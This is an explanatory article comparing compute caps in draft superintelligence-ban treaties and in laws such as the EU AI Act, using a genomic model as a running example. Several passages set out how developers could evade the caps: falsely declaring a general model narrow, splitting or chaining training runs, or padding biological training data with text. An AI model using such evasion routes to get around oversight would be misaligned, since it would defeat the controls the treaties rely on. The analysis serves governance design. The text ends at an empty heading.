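# Compute caps that apply to AI systems regardless of claimed narrowness

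## What a training-compute cap is and why narrow systems raise a question

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI system. Proposals for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, usually include such a cap. Most people who propose such bans also want scientists to keep building specialised systems, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins or next week's weather. The two aims are easy to reconcile while specialised systems stay small. No such ban is in force. In the conference version of one draft treaty, published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

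Suppose that it did, and that the cap was 10^24 operations. That figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fuller text of that draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. A genetics laboratory files a declaration that it wants to train a model on DNA from thousands of species, so that doctors can tell harmful mutations from harmless ones. The training needs 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the cap. The model will never write an essay or a computer program. The inspectors could refuse because the cap applies to everyone, agree if the treaty sets a higher cap for specialised work, or send the laboratory to a committee that can grant exceptions.

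The treaty's drafters have to choose one of these answers long before any laboratory applies. Few authors have written about the choice directly, so much of the argument on each side is inferred from writing about related problems.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly shows the model data, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the parameters a little. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which are usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used in training.

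People often confuse this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the genetics laboratory's run would take one chip about 200 years, or about 10,500 chips one week. The real figures would be higher, because chips run well below their rated speed in practice. The cap treats the two cases alike because it limits the total number of operations, not how fast they are performed.

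For a transformer, the design behind today's language models and many models of biological sequences, a rule of thumb gives the total in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit of data a model takes in, typically a fragment of a word in a language model and often a single DNA letter in a genomic one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the model, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

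Suppose the laboratory plans to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 11 trillion DNA letters. The training run would take about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which an inspector can calculate before training starts. The formula also gives a rough idea of what the laboratory would lose if the run were refused. A run with half the parameters or half the data would fit under the cap, so the laboratory could still train a smaller model. How much the loss of the larger model matters depends on the science.

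### Why the proposals cap compute instead of capability

Drafters would rather ban dangerous capabilities than large training runs. Scher and colleagues say so, and explain that nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before its developers have trained it. A ban on capabilities would therefore take effect too late to prevent a dangerous system from being built. In a post on how it chose its limits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that once developers can measure a dangerous capability, the dangerous system already exists and may be impossible to contain.

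Researchers can use training compute to forecast a model's average error on data held back from training, through regular relationships known as scaling laws. Companies use these laws to plan large models from small experiments. But the error score means little on its own, as the Institute points out, and nobody has a dependable way to convert it into real-world skill. The laws also assume that methods and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

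Compute has practical advantages over capability as the basis for a cap. Developers of large models already calculate the total before training because it costs millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer has used without reading the customer's code or data. A developer who reduces the total to evade the cap, while keeping the same methods, ends up with a weaker model.

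Large training runs also require hardware that inspectors can look for. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for caps on both training and operation, likens large amounts of computation to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of the chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that total much sooner would require far more chips.

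For these reasons, caps are common in treaty proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of these proposals, describes their shared pattern as a compute threshold above which regulation applies. The simplest version is a ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute, which Miotti (2023) proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*.

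Training compute is still a rough measure of risk, because compute tracks error, error tracks capability, and capability tracks risk, each only loosely. Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and should generally choose safety measures using better evidence. A prohibition relies much more heavily on the threshold. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods and data, also lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold drop each year. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable systems over time. Scher and colleagues propose setting the cap below the level of today's leading models and also restricting research into better training methods.

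Heim and Koessler's objection applies especially to the genetics laboratory, because the evidence linking compute to capability comes mainly from general-purpose models rather than specialized ones like a DNA model.

### Narrow systems and false declarations

A narrow system is an AI system built for a limited set of tasks, and it must be retrained before it can take on new ones. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A general-purpose system handles a wide range of tasks, including many it wasn't trained for. Aguirre's test for narrowness is whether a system resembles ordinary software, in that its results may surprise its makers but the range of tasks it performs does not. For example, a chess program can find a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will not start drafting contracts.

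The proposals aim to spare narrow systems. Aguirre argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, and a narrow system lacks generality by definition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says its limits should let the world have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk, and acknowledges that setting a limit too low would give up a huge amount of value. The research rules in MIRI's draft therefore permit and encourage work on drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive ability.

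Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Aguirre himself would regulate an expert system for virology more strictly, even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own. The danger is what a person could do with it, and a treaty against superintelligence is poorly suited to that problem. The argument for leniency is only that narrow systems contribute little to the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

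An exemption frees a system declared to be narrow from some or all of the regime's prohibitions. For example, a treaty might leave research on genomic models unrestricted but still hold their training to the common cap. Any exemption requires somebody to decide which systems are narrow, and the stated task of a training run is weak evidence of that. Aguirre points out that some people have called language models narrow because they are trained to predict words, yet predicting words well takes so many different abilities that the result is a general system.

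The software for a genomic transformer, which learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, can be almost identical to the software for a language model, which learns to predict the next fragment of text. The two differ mostly in their data. An inspector who reads "sequence prediction, 30 billion parameters" on a form therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model will be general, and has to examine the data the developer will train it on.

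A developer could therefore falsely declare a general-purpose training run as narrow to obtain an exemption. If narrow systems are allowed more compute than others, any company or government that wants a bigger general-purpose model has a motive to relabel it. No one knows how often inspectors would be fooled. Scher (2025) presented the case for a treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, but counted telling benign AI from dangerous AI among the hard parts of verifying one.

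### One cap, a higher limit, or exceptions by permission

A uniform cap sets one training-compute limit for every system, whatever its declared purpose. The genetics laboratory therefore gets no exemption from the cap, though it may still be exempt from other rules, such as research restrictions or extra liability. The cap is a backstop in case the check on purpose fails. If a developer passes off a language model as a genomic one and the inspectors believe the claim, the developer still cannot train the model with more compute than the cap allows.

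Aguirre calls his own cap, 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any AI model's output, a "hard backstop" for limiting capabilities. His scheme does offer relief to developers of narrow systems, but only from strict liability, the rule that makes a developer answer for harm without proof of fault. He does not specifically present the cap as a defence against false declarations; that use is an inference. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. A uniform cap likewise removes the need to judge intent, whether applicants are honest or not, because inspectors count operations and arguments about purpose cannot raise the limit.

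The cap burdens honest developers. A separate, higher limit for narrow systems would let the genetics laboratory go ahead, and the best support for it comes from the reasoning behind compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold for a specialised field makes sense only if compute and risk are strongly related in that field. They were unsure that this is true of specialised biological tools, because there is little research on scaling in that area and data quality matters much more. They were discussing reporting and evaluation requirements. If the link is too weak to justify those, it is presumably too weak to justify a ban, although they do not draw that conclusion.

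On this view, the refusal holds back medicine and makes the world no safer from superintelligence, unless the laboratory is lying. Real genomic models pose little danger, so a uniform cap mainly guards against other systems that could pass for them. Its value therefore depends on p, the probability that a deliberately false declaration passes the check. If p is zero, the uniform cap blocks useful work and adds no protection. If p is close to one, in practice anyone prepared to lie can train up to the higher limit. Defenders of a higher limit have to show that inspectors can keep p low even when a capable government is trying to deceive them. Defenders of a uniform cap have to show that science can live within it, or that the added protection justifies what science loses. The size of the gap between the two limits also matters, because a successful cheat gains only that much extra compute.

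Scher and colleagues offer an intermediate answer, a uniform cap with authorised exceptions. Their draft lets the treaty's technical body authorise carve-outs for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and a carve-out may allow training above the cap under that body's oversight. The director-general has to deem the activity safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. The genetics laboratory therefore could not exceed the cap just by declaring its model narrow. It would have to request permission, and the officials could attach conditions, ask for the data, or refuse.

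The compromise keeps the cap as a backstop for every run without permission. For a run with permission, the cap is removed or raised, and safety depends on the judgement of the people who granted permission and on their monitoring of the run. A government with a veto can also block a rival's genomics programme for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, a problem that neither of the simpler rules has to the same degree.

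## How existing proposals and laws treat large narrow systems

Almost every proposal or law on record would treat the genetics laboratory's 2 × 10^24 FLOP run differently from the others. The MIRI draft would forbid it unless officials made an exception. Miotti's treaty would forbid it without exception. Aguirre's plan would permit it, because his cap is 500 times the compute of the run. European law would probably not apply its general-purpose AI duties to it. An American executive order, since revoked, would have required the laboratory to report the run to the government, but not necessarily a language model trained with the same amount of compute.

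None of the proposals includes a separate, higher cap for narrow systems. They don't discuss that option either, so a drafter has to infer the reasons for leaving it out from how the provisions fit together.

### Exceptions by permission

Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, about what 16 H100 chips can do in a week, without telling the authorities. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Training above 10^24 FLOP would be prohibited. MIRI estimates that a run at the Strict Threshold costs around a million dollars, so the limit would affect well-funded research groups as well as technology companies.

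These limits apply to narrow systems because the draft defines AI very broadly, to include any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or taking actions. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad and want a later version to exclude clearly safe software such as spellcheckers. They kept the definition broad because a tighter one might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by methods that technically fall outside it. The same reasoning counts against a loose exemption for narrow systems, although they do not extend it that far.

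A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, the further training of a finished model. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Nobody can recall them, but a treaty can stop people from making them much stronger. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, with no exception for narrow models. A laboratory improving an old genomic model would therefore face a tenth of the limit for training a new one. At 30 billion parameters, it could train the old model on about 560 billion more DNA letters, or a new one on about 5.6 trillion. The draft justifies the rule only by the need to contain powerful existing models, so the effect on scientific ones may be unintended.

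If the laboratory went ahead with its 2 × 10^24 FLOP run without asking permission, the other parties would have to assume under Article II that it was trying to build superintelligence. The article gives the developer no way to rebut that assumption, even if the model only reads DNA. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, lists the measures that states could then take, from trade restrictions and visa bans up to narrowly targeted military action as a last resort. A research group could expose its country to these measures by training a model that posed no danger, so it has a strong reason to apply for permission first.

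Paragraph 4 of Article IV allows carve-outs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other safe activities. A carve-out can lift the cap for a run, and it can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The presumption might matter more to many scientific projects, since medium-sized runs would normally be approved. In their overview of the agreement, Scher and colleagues describe a coalition that encourages safe, application-specific AI and makes explicit carve-outs for it. Under the article itself, however, the technical body "may" grant a carve-out, but no applicant has a right to one.

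The paragraph sets no upper limit on an authorised run. It also names fields of activity, which are a poor guide to how general a model is. A chatbot for doctors, for example, is medical technology built on a general-purpose language model. Aguirre points out that even self-driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough. So officials would still have to judge how general each system is.

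It is also unclear whether officials would approve single runs or whole categories. MIRI refers to authorising "certain kinds of specialized training runs", which suggests categories. If officials approved all genomic models up to 10^25 FLOP, for example, they would in effect have created a higher limit for narrow systems. This would weaken the backstop, because anyone who could pass off a language model as a genomic one could train it up to that higher limit.

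The draft's rules on research depend much more on purpose. Article VIII leaves application-specific research unrestricted, so the laboratory's biologists could study genomic models freely, though they would still need permission for a large training run. The article does restrict improvements in training methods that would dramatically cut the compute needed for general-purpose systems. The biologists would have to be careful here, because a method that reduced the compute needed to train a DNA transformer might work equally well on a language model.

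Scher and colleagues do not explain why purpose matters in the article on research but not in the one on training. A likely reason is that a rule on training can set a limit on the number of operations, while a rule on research has to describe in words what it forbids. A research rule that ignored purpose would cover most of machine learning. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues observe that numerical caps avoid disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. "Narrow" is a qualitative word, and two governments that distrust each other would have every reason to interpret it differently.

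*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty, whose authors stress that they are not policymakers, has the same limits, presumption about intent and list of activities that might earn a carve-out as the MIRI draft. The two differ in who can grant exceptions. The MIRI draft's executive council starts with only the United States and China. The book's treaty has a council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote, or ten votes if every member votes.

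The choice of council would change which projects get an exception. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's decision stands unless the US or China objects. Under the book's treaty, a project needs active support from many governments, but no single government can block it. A genomics programme that the US opposed would therefore be denied an exception under the MIRI draft but could still get one under the book's treaty.

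Under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council can change the compute thresholds by a simple majority. On a literal reading, this makes it easier to raise the cap for every AI system in the world than to exempt one cancer project. The treaty is an illustrative draft that its authors expect experts to rework, and a drafter who borrowed from it would probably want to make exemptions easier to approve than a higher cap.

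### Caps with no exception for narrow systems

*Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The cap is the same for systems claimed to be narrow, but these systems can qualify for milder liability and lighter regulation. To qualify for the milder liability rule, a developer must prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is narrow, and get it approved by an agency or an accredited auditor.

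Aguirre's tiers of regulation also treat purpose and compute separately. He rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. He rates AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality, and a system strong in only one of the three qualities would face no requirements during training. Developers of a system strong in all three would need advance approval of their safety plans. The highest tier depends on compute, and he would prohibit training in that tier until governments agree to lift the cap.

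Aguirre's cap applies to narrow systems too, although the wording of that tier leaves some doubt. The tier covers any model that "also" exceeds the compute limits, which could mean only a model that is already strong in all three qualities. But his main provision limits the compute behind "any AI model output", and his example of how to begin has the American government asking companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, with no mention of purpose.

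Aguirre can apply his limit without exceptions because it is so high. When he wrote, in March 2025, nobody had trained a system that large, and he notes that some of the most capable narrow systems use far less computation. A uniform cap at that level would hinder science very little, but it would also let developers build powerful general-purpose models. He accepts that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low, and relies on liability and licensing for those models. Scher and colleagues set their cap low enough to keep developers below the current frontier. A cap that low can block legitimate scientific work, which probably explains why they included carve-outs and Aguirre did not, though neither text compares the two approaches.

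Miotti proposes a low cap with no exceptions. His 2023 draft treaty would require states to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. One of his several alternative definitions of AI covers any artificial system that can learn from experience when exposed to data, which clearly includes the laboratory's DNA model.

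Miotti's proposal includes a compute cap and a separate clause that bans human-level AI, however little compute it takes. He defines such AI as performing well on a wide variety of tasks "without being constrained to a narrow or specific domain". A chess program therefore cannot breach the ban, however well it plays, but it could breach the compute cap if somebody trained it with enough operations. Miotti seems to have left generality out of the cap deliberately, since he made it a condition of the ban, but he does not give a reason.

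The treaty lets states add rules based on a system's field, so a government could set a stricter limit for biology but could not let its own biologists exceed the common cap. The international agency that Miotti wants states to create could adjust the thresholds, but the only ground he gives for lifting the ban is compelling evidence that the agency can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The genetics laboratory might therefore have to wait until researchers had learned to build such systems safely, which is unrelated to its own work.

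The laboratory's allowance would probably shrink in the meantime. Miotti proposes yearly reviews and expects the thresholds to fall, because better methods will let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. If the required compute fell threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and the agency lowered the cap to match, the laboratory would lose almost nine-tenths of its allowance in two years, leaving a cap of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The cause would be progress in general-purpose AI, though some of the new methods might help the laboratory's own models too. The problem is worse under the MIRI draft, because its director-general can change the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk. An exception for a narrow project would have to specify whether a sudden cut applied to it.

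ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, has published both a plan for a ban and a milder licensing scheme. The ban plan, *A Narrow Path*, would begin with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Aguirre endorses it and thinks it would take even more political will than his own proposal. He describes it as more centralised, with a single international body controlling all frontier development and clear categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions.

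ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, proposes requiring a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down. Data centres above a certain computing speed would need a separate licence.

The brief contains no rule for narrow systems, and its wording is ambiguous about them. In one passage the regulator's standards apply to models above certain compute thresholds "and general intelligence benchmarks", which might exempt an enormous weather model that would fail any test of general intelligence. The training licence, however, depends on compute alone. On the stricter reading, the weather model's developers would need to apply for a licence but could expect the regulator to view their application favourably, because ControlAI wants to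 prohibit systems that surpass people in general tasks, improve other AI systems or escape their intended environment, and a weather model does none of these. The genetics laboratory would need no licence, because its training run uses only a fifth of the threshold.

Licensing also reduces what a developer can gain by lying about purpose. In ControlAI's scheme, every applicant above 10^25 FLOP has to satisfy the regulator about safety, so a false claim of narrowness might shorten the review but would not avoid it. The brief does not make this argument, and it holds only if the regulator examines supposedly narrow applications with some care.

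### Laws that leave narrow models out

The laws that use compute thresholds impose duties on large models but still let developers train them. Legislators use the thresholds to identify the models that "warrant regulatory attention", as Pistillo and colleagues put it. Narrowness matters a great deal for this purpose, because officials have little reason to give attention to a model that can only forecast rain.

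The European Union has spelled this out in the most detail. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had special obligations since 2 August 2025. About two weeks before that date, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it decides whether a model is general-purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

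A specialised model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP falls outside the rules if it lacks general capabilities across a broad range of tasks. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples. A transcription model produces text, as a chatbot does, but can only write down what somebody has said, so officials cannot rely on the type of output alone and have to consider what else the model can do. The genetics laboratory's model would presumably be exempt both because it generates no language and because it performs few tasks.

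A model below the EU's compute threshold may still qualify as general-purpose, and a model above it may not, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary for lawyers from Technology's Legal Edge. Classification depends on whether the model displays "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined. The commentary suggests that the vagueness is probably deliberate, so that the rules can keep up with the technology, but finds that it leaves companies uncertain about their position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each model will need its own assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

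The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and it classifies the model as posing systemic risk. This classification applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model could apparently exceed 10^25 FLOP, or even 10^26, without receiving it, although other parts of the Act might still apply to how people used the model. On this reading, European law is more lenient toward narrow systems than a higher compute limit would be, because no amount of compute brings them under the general-purpose rules. The law therefore has no backstop if officials misjudge a model's generality.

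Wrongly classifying a model as narrow is less serious under the EU AI Act than it would be under a treaty banning superintelligence. Aguirre complains that the Act restricts only the deployment of superintelligence in Europe, not its development. This makes classification easier, because officials can test a finished model before deciding how general it is. If they wrongly treat it as narrow, its developer avoids some duties until somebody notices. An inspector enforcing a ban has to classify a model before it exists, and a mistake could let a developer build the system the treaty is supposed to prevent. A treaty drafter could borrow the Act's test of generality, but would need to back it with a compute limit.

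California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, excludes narrow systems because it covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only interprets DNA does not meet that definition at any size. Developers of covered models have duties such as reporting serious safety incidents, but the law lets them continue training.

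A reader of MIRI's post about its thresholds compared these figures with MIRI's own and expected resistance, because 10^24 FLOP is far below anything that current law treats as frontier. The reader suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political feasibility. A member of MIRI's team largely agreed and replied that the post focused on safety analysis. A lower limit catches more narrow scientific models, which makes an exemption more valuable to both honest and dishonest developers.

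### Lower limits for dangerous fields

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, was stricter with certain narrow models than with general ones. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold was only 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The genetics laboratory's run would have been 20 times over the biological threshold, while a language model trained with the same compute would have reached only 2% of the general threshold.

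The order thus treated biological models as more dangerous per FLOP, deserving scrutiny at a thousandth of the compute. The argument for this is that the abilities a model gains from compute depend on its training data. A language model trains on law, cookery, programming and many other subjects, while a sequence model trains only on biology. If a thousandth of a language model's training data concerned biological sequences, a run of 10^26 FLOP would put roughly 10^23 FLOP into that subject, the same as a sequence model at the order's lower threshold. The order contains no such derivation, and a model's abilities do not divide so neatly, but the arithmetic shows how somebody could defend a thousandfold gap.

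The argument also depends on the kind of harm. A person who wants to make a virus more dangerous can supply the intention and do the laboratory work, so the AI system needs neither autonomy nor general knowledge to be useful. Aguirre's stricter treatment of virology systems fits this argument. It is an exception to tiers that mostly follow general capability, and he notes that the former order treated biological capabilities somewhat similarly.

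Heim and Koessler's doubts about compute thresholds for specialised biological tools weaken the case. If data quality matters much more than the amount of compute, a lower threshold will often pick out the wrong models. A small model trained on carefully chosen data about dangerous viruses could be more hazardous than a huge one trained on plant genomes, and the order did not distinguish between viral and plant DNA. The genetics laboratory would also have had to report, despite its medical purpose. Reporting would be a modest burden for such a laboratory, but a ban at 10^23 FLOP would end the project.

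The word "primarily" would also have given developers a reason to disguise biological models as general ones. If "primarily" meant more than half of the training data, a developer could claim the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, by mixing in slightly more text than DNA. This would only roughly double the compute. Inspectors who apply different limits to different fields therefore have to examine the training data even when nobody has asked for an exemption.

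In a treaty against superintelligence, a lower limit still has an advantage over a higher one because it leaves the common cap intact. A developer who disguises a biological model to escape the lower limit is bound by the cap that applies to everyone else. A treaty could hold every system to 10^24 FLOP and require closer supervision of biological models well below that point. Miotti's treaty already allows states to add such rules for themselves.

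Whether the rules belong in the same treaty is less clear. Scher and colleagues include new biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI, but they think humanity could probably survive such catastrophes, and they wrote their draft mainly to prevent AI systems from permanently disempowering people. Biological models might be better handled in a separate agreement, with inspectors who can tell a vaccine project from a weapons project. If a drafter combines the two aims, medicine will be the hardest field to handle. It is one of the few fields that Scher and colleagues suggest might get an exception to the cap, but it relies on the kind of data that the executive order singled out for stricter treatment. A genetics laboratory could therefore be allowed a larger training run than anyone else and also be supervised more closely.

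| Instrument | Limit | Treatment of narrow systems | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft agreement | Approval needed above 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 for training and 10^23 for post-training | Same limits; the technical body may authorise exceptions, subject to an American or Chinese veto; application-specific research unrestricted | Proposal, November 2025 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draft treaty | Same figures | Same limits; exceptions need two-thirds of a fifteen-member council | Proposal, 2025 |
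| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10^27 FLOP | Same cap; milder liability and lighter regulation | Proposal, March 2025 |
| Miotti, draft treaty | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Same limits, no exceptions; states may add stricter rules by field | Proposal, 2023 |
| ControlAI, regulator brief | Training licence above 10^25 FLOP | No separate rule | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, with European Commission guidelines | General-purpose duties from about 10^23 FLOP; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | Outside the general-purpose rules at any size if the model lacks generality | Duties apply since August 2025; guidelines not binding |
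| California SB 53 | Duties above 10^26 FLOP | Outside the definition of a foundation model | State law, signed September 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Reporting above 10^26 FLOP | Lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |

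## Counting and checking the compute of a training run

Inspectors need to know the total compute of a narrow system's training run, whether a treaty sets a uniform cap or a higher limit for science. Suppose the genetics laboratory gives up its run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP and plans a model with half as many parameters. It reports about 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the cap in the MIRI draft. The treaty has to define which operations count toward that figure, and inspectors have to verify it independently.

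### Which operations count

The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI system's parameters. Scher and colleagues list initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), large searches for good training settings, and self-play (in which a system learns from games against itself). Computation that doesn't change the parameters, such as preparing training data, apparently doesn't count.

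Aguirre counts much more computation in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. He defines the total through a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation that could have changed the model's output if its own result had been different. The graph includes data preparation and, if another AI model produced some of the data, that model's training. The count continues backwards until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. For a single model trained on human-made data, the total is the training compute that developers usually report.

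A third rule, circulated informally, uses a cut-off date. Developers would count all the compute in a model's history since, for example, September 2021, including compute used for the base model they started from and for any models that generated training data. Data that provably existed before the cut-off would need no further accounting.

The rules also differ in how they treat numerical precision. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and more bits mean smaller rounding errors. Developers of language models mostly use 16-bit numbers (FP16) and increasingly 8-bit ones (FP8), because chips process them faster. Scientists often need 32 or 64 bits, since small errors can build up over millions of steps.

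The MIRI draft counts either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. It doesn't specify how to convert between formats, but it measures chip capacity by multiplying operations by bits, which suggests that one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. If so, switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce a developer's count, because the actual number of operations is then the higher figure. A scientist's 32-bit operations count double, and 64-bit operations count four times.

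Weighting operations by bits has some logic, although Scher and colleagues do not explain it. A chip typically performs about half as many operations per second when each number has twice as many bits, so the weighting roughly measures how much of the chip's time a run takes. But it is a poor measure of what the model learns. The informal proposal would base the weights on evidence about how well models train in each format, and suggests 1.0 for an 8-bit operation, 1.2 for 16-bit, 1.3 for 32-bit and 1.33 for 64-bit. A 32-bit operation would then count for only 8% more than a 16-bit one. Aguirre sets no weights for precision.

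Consider how the rules would treat three hypothetical scientific models:

- The genetics laboratory trains its smaller model in 32-bit numbers.
- A chemistry group needs only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model in 16-bit numbers, but first spends 10^25 FLOP on physical simulations in 64-bit numbers to produce the data.
- A protein group trains a model on known structures, uses it to predict more structures, trains a new model on both, and then repeats the process once. Each of its three models takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit numbers.

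| Model | Only operations that update parameters, weighted by bits (MIRI draft) | Whole causal history (Aguirre) | History since a fixed date, with mild weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic model in 32-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Chemistry model on simulated data | 2 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25, or 2.4 × 10^23 if the simulations are older than the date |
| Third protein model, leaving out the small cost of the predictions | 4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

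All three totals are far below Aguirre's own cap of 10^27. But if a drafter combined his counting rule with a cap of 10^24, the chemistry group would be ten times over the cap because of physics software that is clearly not superintelligent.

A model's history matters because one AI system can pass on its abilities to another. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the small model ends up more capable than its own training compute suggests. Aguirre therefore adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. A simulation of molecules has no general abilities to pass on, so a drafter could count the history of AI-generated data and leave simulations out. But some simulation software now contains neural networks, so inspectors would sometimes have to decide which kind of data they had.

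The protein group's compute total depends heavily on how it organises its work. If it makes predictions, stops, and then trains a new model from scratch, only the new training counts under the MIRI draft. If a single program alternates between predicting and learning, the process looks more like self-play, and the operations spent on predictions presumably count too. Under Aguirre's rule, a biologist who corrected the predictions by hand between generations might reset the count. It is less clear whether deleting unreliable predictions would be a "significant change".

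Aguirre's rule can be the looser of the two. Suppose a weather group trains 20 versions of a model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP each and keeps the best. Aguirre leaves out trials that people discard on their own judgement, so the group's total is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, all 20 might count as one large search for good settings, with a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would break the cap. The draft doesn't specify how big a search must be to count as "large-scale".

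### Splitting and chaining runs

A developer could try to stay under a cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by training a model further in stages. The MIRI draft sets its thresholds for each run, and its articles on definitions and training contain no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would total 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the post-training limit, even though each round stayed under it.

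Developers need approval for each of those rounds because each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would see the pattern and could refuse approval. The safeguard against smaller, unreported runs is the hardware, since a hundred runs of 10^22 FLOP take as long on the same chips as one run of 10^24 FLOP.

Aguirre's rule covers chaining automatically, because each stage's compute counts toward the next stage's total. But it would also affect honest laboratories that keep their models up to date. If the genetics laboratory added new species to its model every year, the total would rise until it reached the cap. The laboratory would then have to stop updating the model or retrain it from scratch, which would waste computation without improving safety.

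The MIRI draft accommodates yearly updates better in principle, but its wording is inconsistent. Article IV applies the 10^23 FLOP limit to any post-training run, but according to the notes, the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. A laboratory that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to post-train a new, approved model would break the rule under the article but perhaps not under the notes. A drafter could fix this by counting all runs on the same parameters toward one total and stating which limit applies to that total.

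### Locating chips and setting a ceiling

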